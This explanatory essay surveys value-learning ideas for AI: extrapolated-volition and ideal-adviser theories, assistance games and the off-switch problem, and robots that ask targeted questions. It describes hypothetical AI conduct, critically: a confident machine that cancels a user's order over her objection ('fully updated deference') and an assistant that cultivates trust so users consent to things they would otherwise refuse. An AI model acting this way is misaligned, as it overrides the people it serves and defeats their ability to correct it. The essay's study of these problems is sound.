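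Yudkowsky didn't think friends should overrule each other based on extrapolated wishes. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thought, the friend's decision should stand, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too eager to interfere. He thought superintelligences needed different precautions. Present AI systems seem closer to the friend than to a superintelligence, since digital twins, which are models meant to imitate particular people, still miss most of their individual tastes. A system that can't predict what someone will say next month shouldn't overrule them based on what they would say after ten years' thought.

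### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers had been considering similar ideas since at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick discussed defining a person's good as what he would want if he could foresee all the consequences of his choices. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommended such "ideal preference" theories as a promising basis for the goals of very powerful machines. They hoped that extrapolation would remove contradictions from people's values and allow moral progress to continue, instead of fixing values as they were when someone wrote them into a machine.

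They also doubted that people know their own wants. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, men looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Very few noticed the switch, and the rest explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although they had chosen a solemn face. The result also suggests that asking people for their reasons can be an unreliable way to learn what they want.

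A fully informed version of a person doesn't always want what the real person needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by the forum user crazy88 and a co-author, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. A version of her who knew everything would already know the time, so she wouldn't want to look it up. Many philosophers therefore ask what the informed version would advise the real person to do, and call that version an ideal adviser.

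In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the approach unworkable. He argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The smoker's adviser might need to know what it is like both to smoke for 40 years and never to have started. It could live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But Sobel doubted that the adviser could then judge each life fairly, and thought the process might drive it mad. He also thought it might find ordinary human life so limited compared with its own that it would conclude the smoker was better off dead.

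The philosopher Connie Rosati made two related objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that the adviser may be a stranger to the person it advises. It might need emotions she lacks to understand all her options, and she might not care what it wanted for her. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to. The second objection is that very different lives can't be compared from any single point of view. An adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality on which to base a preference.

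Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options. They would largely not apply to one who knew only as much as the real person could know. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, proposes a similar limit, arguing that what an informed self could reasonably want a person to want depends on what it could reliably convey to her. This modest version is probably enough for the smoker, who can find out whether most people who quit are glad they did without living every possible life.

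An AI also has an easier task than the philosophers. They were trying to define what is good for a person, so they needed a definition that worked in every case, but as crazy88 points out, an AI needs only a reasonably accurate estimate. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, similarly replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, a standard that probably no moral system could meet.

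crazy88 suggests a parliament so that no single adviser has to live many lives. The AI would simulate many versions of the smoker who had developed differently, and have them vote and trade votes. But somebody would have to choose the members and the rules, and if most of the possible lives led to madness, most members chosen at random would be mad. One commenter asked why voting should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts it as a complete answer to conflicts between people. The voting rule could also matter a great deal, as it did for Freedman's juries.

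Another commenter, who refers to himself as Eliezer, says that if he were addicted to heroin he would think it was a wonderful idea, but he wouldn't want an AI to give him any for that reason. He suggests that the AI should judge possible lives by his present values, including his present views about acquiring new desires. This works well for someone who has never taken heroin, but the smoker is already addicted, so her present values may themselves need correcting.

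Another question is why anyone should correct a person's desires at all. The philosopher David Enoch compares it to fixing a watch. Fixing a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But many of these theories hold that a person's desires are what make something good for her, so there seems to be no independent fact for the corrected desires to match. Sobel (2009) answers in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information gives her a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone comparing ice creams might clean her palate between flavours for the same reason, even though only her own taste decides which is best.

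Sobel's answer justifies telling the smoker about her lungs. It less clearly justifies removing her craving or making her a better person, which would be more like changing her taste in ice cream. It therefore supports Yudkowsky's condition about having more knowledge better than his condition about being the people we wish we were. *On the limits of idealized values* concludes that a person's hypothetical selves can't tell her what to value unless she chooses to let them. On that view, an AI that had worked out what the smoker would want if she were informed could offer it as advice, which she could turn down.

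### Whether people's wishes would agree

CEV also requires different people's wishes to agree. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that knowledge would bring those wishes closer together. Suppose one person wants to worship Jesus and another Allah. If both learned that neither existed, their desires might converge to some degree. But some disagreements don't depend on facts. Two people could agree about all the risks of smoking and still disagree about whether the pleasure is worth a shorter life. They can each decide whether to smoke, but they can't each decide whether their town bans cigarettes. Muehlhauser and Helm list the degree of convergence as an open question.

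Yudkowsky himself thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover. In his proposal, a strong and clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so agreement doesn't mean a majority vote. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would have to fail visibly and safely, for example by shutting itself down, so disagreement would mostly make CEV less useful, not more dangerous. But for this to work, the AI must be able to compare the strength of different people's wishes and notice when its predictions are unreliable.

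The people who build the AI can't stay neutral either. Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, but they would have to choose the procedure for counting the votes. He acknowledged that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each of which would be acceptable by its own standards.

The programmers would also have to decide which influences on a person count as good arguments. Arbital warns that a pattern of rotating spirals might change someone's mind by effectively hacking her brain. It says the AI should use conditions that people would endorse to distinguish valid arguments from those that merely change minds. Those conditions are normative assumptions, so extrapolation can't do without such assumptions.

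### When asking beats acting

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a different approach, now known as the assistance game. A person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The machine starts out uncertain and learns from what she does, what she says and how she corrects it. If she reaches for the off switch, the machine has evidence that it is doing something she doesn't want, and so has a reason to let her switch it off.

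Suppose an AI has to decide what to do about the smoker's latest order. If she would want it cancelled on reflection, cancelling is worth 10 points to her, and if she wouldn't, cancelling costs her 10. Leaving the order alone is worth 0. The AI thinks there is a 60% chance that she would want it cancelled, and asking her costs 1 point because it annoys her. If she always answers correctly, the expected values are:

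cancel without asking = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

ask, then do as she says = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

Asking is better because it gets nearly all the benefit of cancelling without the risk of cancelling an order she wanted. The advantage shrinks if she sometimes gives the wrong answer.

| How often her answer is wrong | Cancel without asking | Leave the order alone | Ask and do as she says |
|---|---|---|---|
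| Never | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 10% of the time | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 30% of the time | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 40% of the time | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If p is the probability that she wants the order cancelled and e is how often she answers wrongly, asking is worth 10(p − e) − 1 and cancelling is worth 20p − 10. So asking is best when p is between 0.1 + e and 0.9 − e. If she never errs, the AI should ask whenever p is between 10% and 90%. If she errs 20% of the time, the range narrows to between 30% and 70%, and at a 40% error rate it disappears.

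Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed a similar choice in 2017, in which a person could switch off a robot, and found that the robot has less reason to let her decide if she is less rational. Such a robot would be most willing to overrule the people who make the most mistakes, which is uncomfortable. The robot also has to estimate how often people are mistaken, which again requires a normative assumption.

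In the table, the smoker's errors are assumed to be random. If a craving made her say "send them" every evening, whatever she really wanted, asking would only annoy her, and its value would be −1. The AI might do better to ask in the morning, but only if her morning answers are the ones that count.

### When the machine stops asking

An AI that keeps learning may eventually become confident enough to act without asking. Suppose it assumes that the smoker's answers are wrong 10% of the time. It is 60% confident in cancelling when it asks her, and she tells it to cancel. Its confidence rises to 93%, above the 80% at which asking is no longer worthwhile, so it would stop asking after one answer.

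If she told it to cancel on three evenings in a row, its confidence would reach 99.9%. If she then objected on the fourth, its confidence would fall only to 99.2%, so it would treat her objection as probably one of her mistakes and cancel the order anyway.

Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The machine accepts correction only while it expects to learn something from it, so its uncertainty doesn't guarantee that people can always stop it. A defender can reply that if the machine is right about what she wants, she loses nothing when it stops deferring. But the machine could be just as confident if its model of her were wrong. In the example, it treats her three requests as independent evidence. If she made all three because she had just seen her doctor and felt she ought to, they are closer to one piece of evidence, and its confidence should be much lower.

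If designers had the machine allow for this, and for the possibility that she has changed her mind, it would go on asking for longer. But they would have to think of the right possibilities in advance, which is the problem of misspecification again. Yudkowsky's rule that a young AI should call a programmer instead of guessing wouldn't help either, because this AI doesn't think it is guessing.

Alternatively, the smoker could have a right to stop the machine regardless of what it predicted she wanted. This would protect her more reliably, but the machine's obedience would no longer result from its uncertainty about her wishes. Its designers would therefore need another way to make a very capable AI comply with her decision.

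Asking can also fail because the machine has influenced the answer. *The Specification Trap* describes a hypothetical assistant that becomes deeply involved in people's lives and builds their trust, because trusting users are easier to assist. The users then agree to things they would never have approved without the relationship. The smoker might say yes to anything such an assistant suggested, and it would record her consent as evidence that it had understood her.

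### Whether there is a reward function to find

All of this assumes that the person has a reward function for the machine to learn. *The Specification Trap* draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. The smoker may care about her own health and her mother's, but there may be no fact about how much of one she would give up for the other. If so, a machine that refined its estimate of this exchange rate would be estimating something that doesn't exist. Asking her more questions might only cause her to construct a preference, as the gamblers seem to have done when they priced their bets.

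A machine could keep a separate score for each value and discard only those options that another option beats on every score. *The Specification Trap* objects that it would still have to choose among the rest by weighing the values against each other, picking arbitrarily or asking a person every time. This is a good objection to a machine that acts alone, but a weaker one to a machine that advises. People already make choices between conflicting values, so the machine could explain the conflict to the smoker and let her decide. That would be practical for a few important decisions a year but not for thousands a day.

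According to *The Specification Trap*, updating the machine's picture of people's values isn't enough either, because the machine still pursues a fixed target between updates. The paper argues for systems whose concepts of what matters can themselves change through their dealings with people. But it concedes that nobody knows whether such systems are possible, and it doesn't explain what would keep them from changing for the worse.

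*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which treats preferences as evidence of people's values, proposes a more practical target. It argues that an AI should follow the norms appropriate to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A good human assistant knows not to cancel her employer's orders behind his back, even if she doesn't know his reward function. An AI following similar norms might cancel the smoker's order only if she had authorised it to, and remind her of her plan to quit only if she had asked for reminders.

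Norms like these would prevent the AI from cancelling her order over her objections, however confident it became. The AI would still need to learn what she wants, since it would be little use if it followed the norms but kept suggesting the wrong things. People would also have to agree on the norms, and they could agree on bad ones. For example, a model trained to follow the norms of 1930 might have consulted a woman's husband before helping her find a job.

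### Questions about what the examples left out

Asking is more useful when the machine knows what to ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from her movements whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

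The method looks at how much each feature varies. Suppose that in three demonstrations the cup tilts by 1, 2 and 1 degrees, but passes 10, 45 and 25 centimetres from the laptop. The robot compares this variation with what it would expect if people were paying attention to each feature and if they weren't. It concludes that the demonstrations cover tilt well and distance badly. A language model helps identify which features are likely to matter, so the robot doesn't ask about an apple on the table. The robot then says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. In simulations, this recovered people's rewards significantly better than asking about features at random or just collecting more demonstrations. People teaching a real robot also gave more informative demonstrations when it told them what it was unsure about.

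A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), spares people the extra demonstrations. The robot shows someone two possible movements and asks which she prefers. It keeps what it has learned about the features she demonstrated well, assumes that irrelevant ones don't matter, and discards what it inferred about the ones she neglected, so its most informative questions are about those. In simulations with one or two neglected features, it scored on average 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain in any set-up was 30.8%, after four questions.

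Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two simulated tasks under each version of the method. The robot learned significantly more when it targeted its questions, and also when it told people which feature to focus on. Doing both helped more than the sum of the two gains. The explanations made the questions easier to answer, but some people found them restrictive. One person wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature over the others. The simulations support this worry. When the robot had people consider only the neglected feature, it learned nothing more about how to balance that feature against the rest, and its score sometimes fell as it asked more questions.

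The test with people was easier than real life in two ways. The researchers told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected, so it didn't have to detect them. They also told the participants what to want, such as for the robot to keep the cup upright and stay away from the laptop. This let the researchers check the robot's conclusions, but it meant the participants didn't have to work out what they wanted before answering.

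The method has a more serious limitation for the smoker. It treats consistent behaviour as a sign that someone cares about what she is doing, and asks about behaviour that varies. She smokes after dinner every evening but buys a different brand of coffee each week, so a machine using this method would ask about the coffee and assume, without asking, that she cares about smoking.
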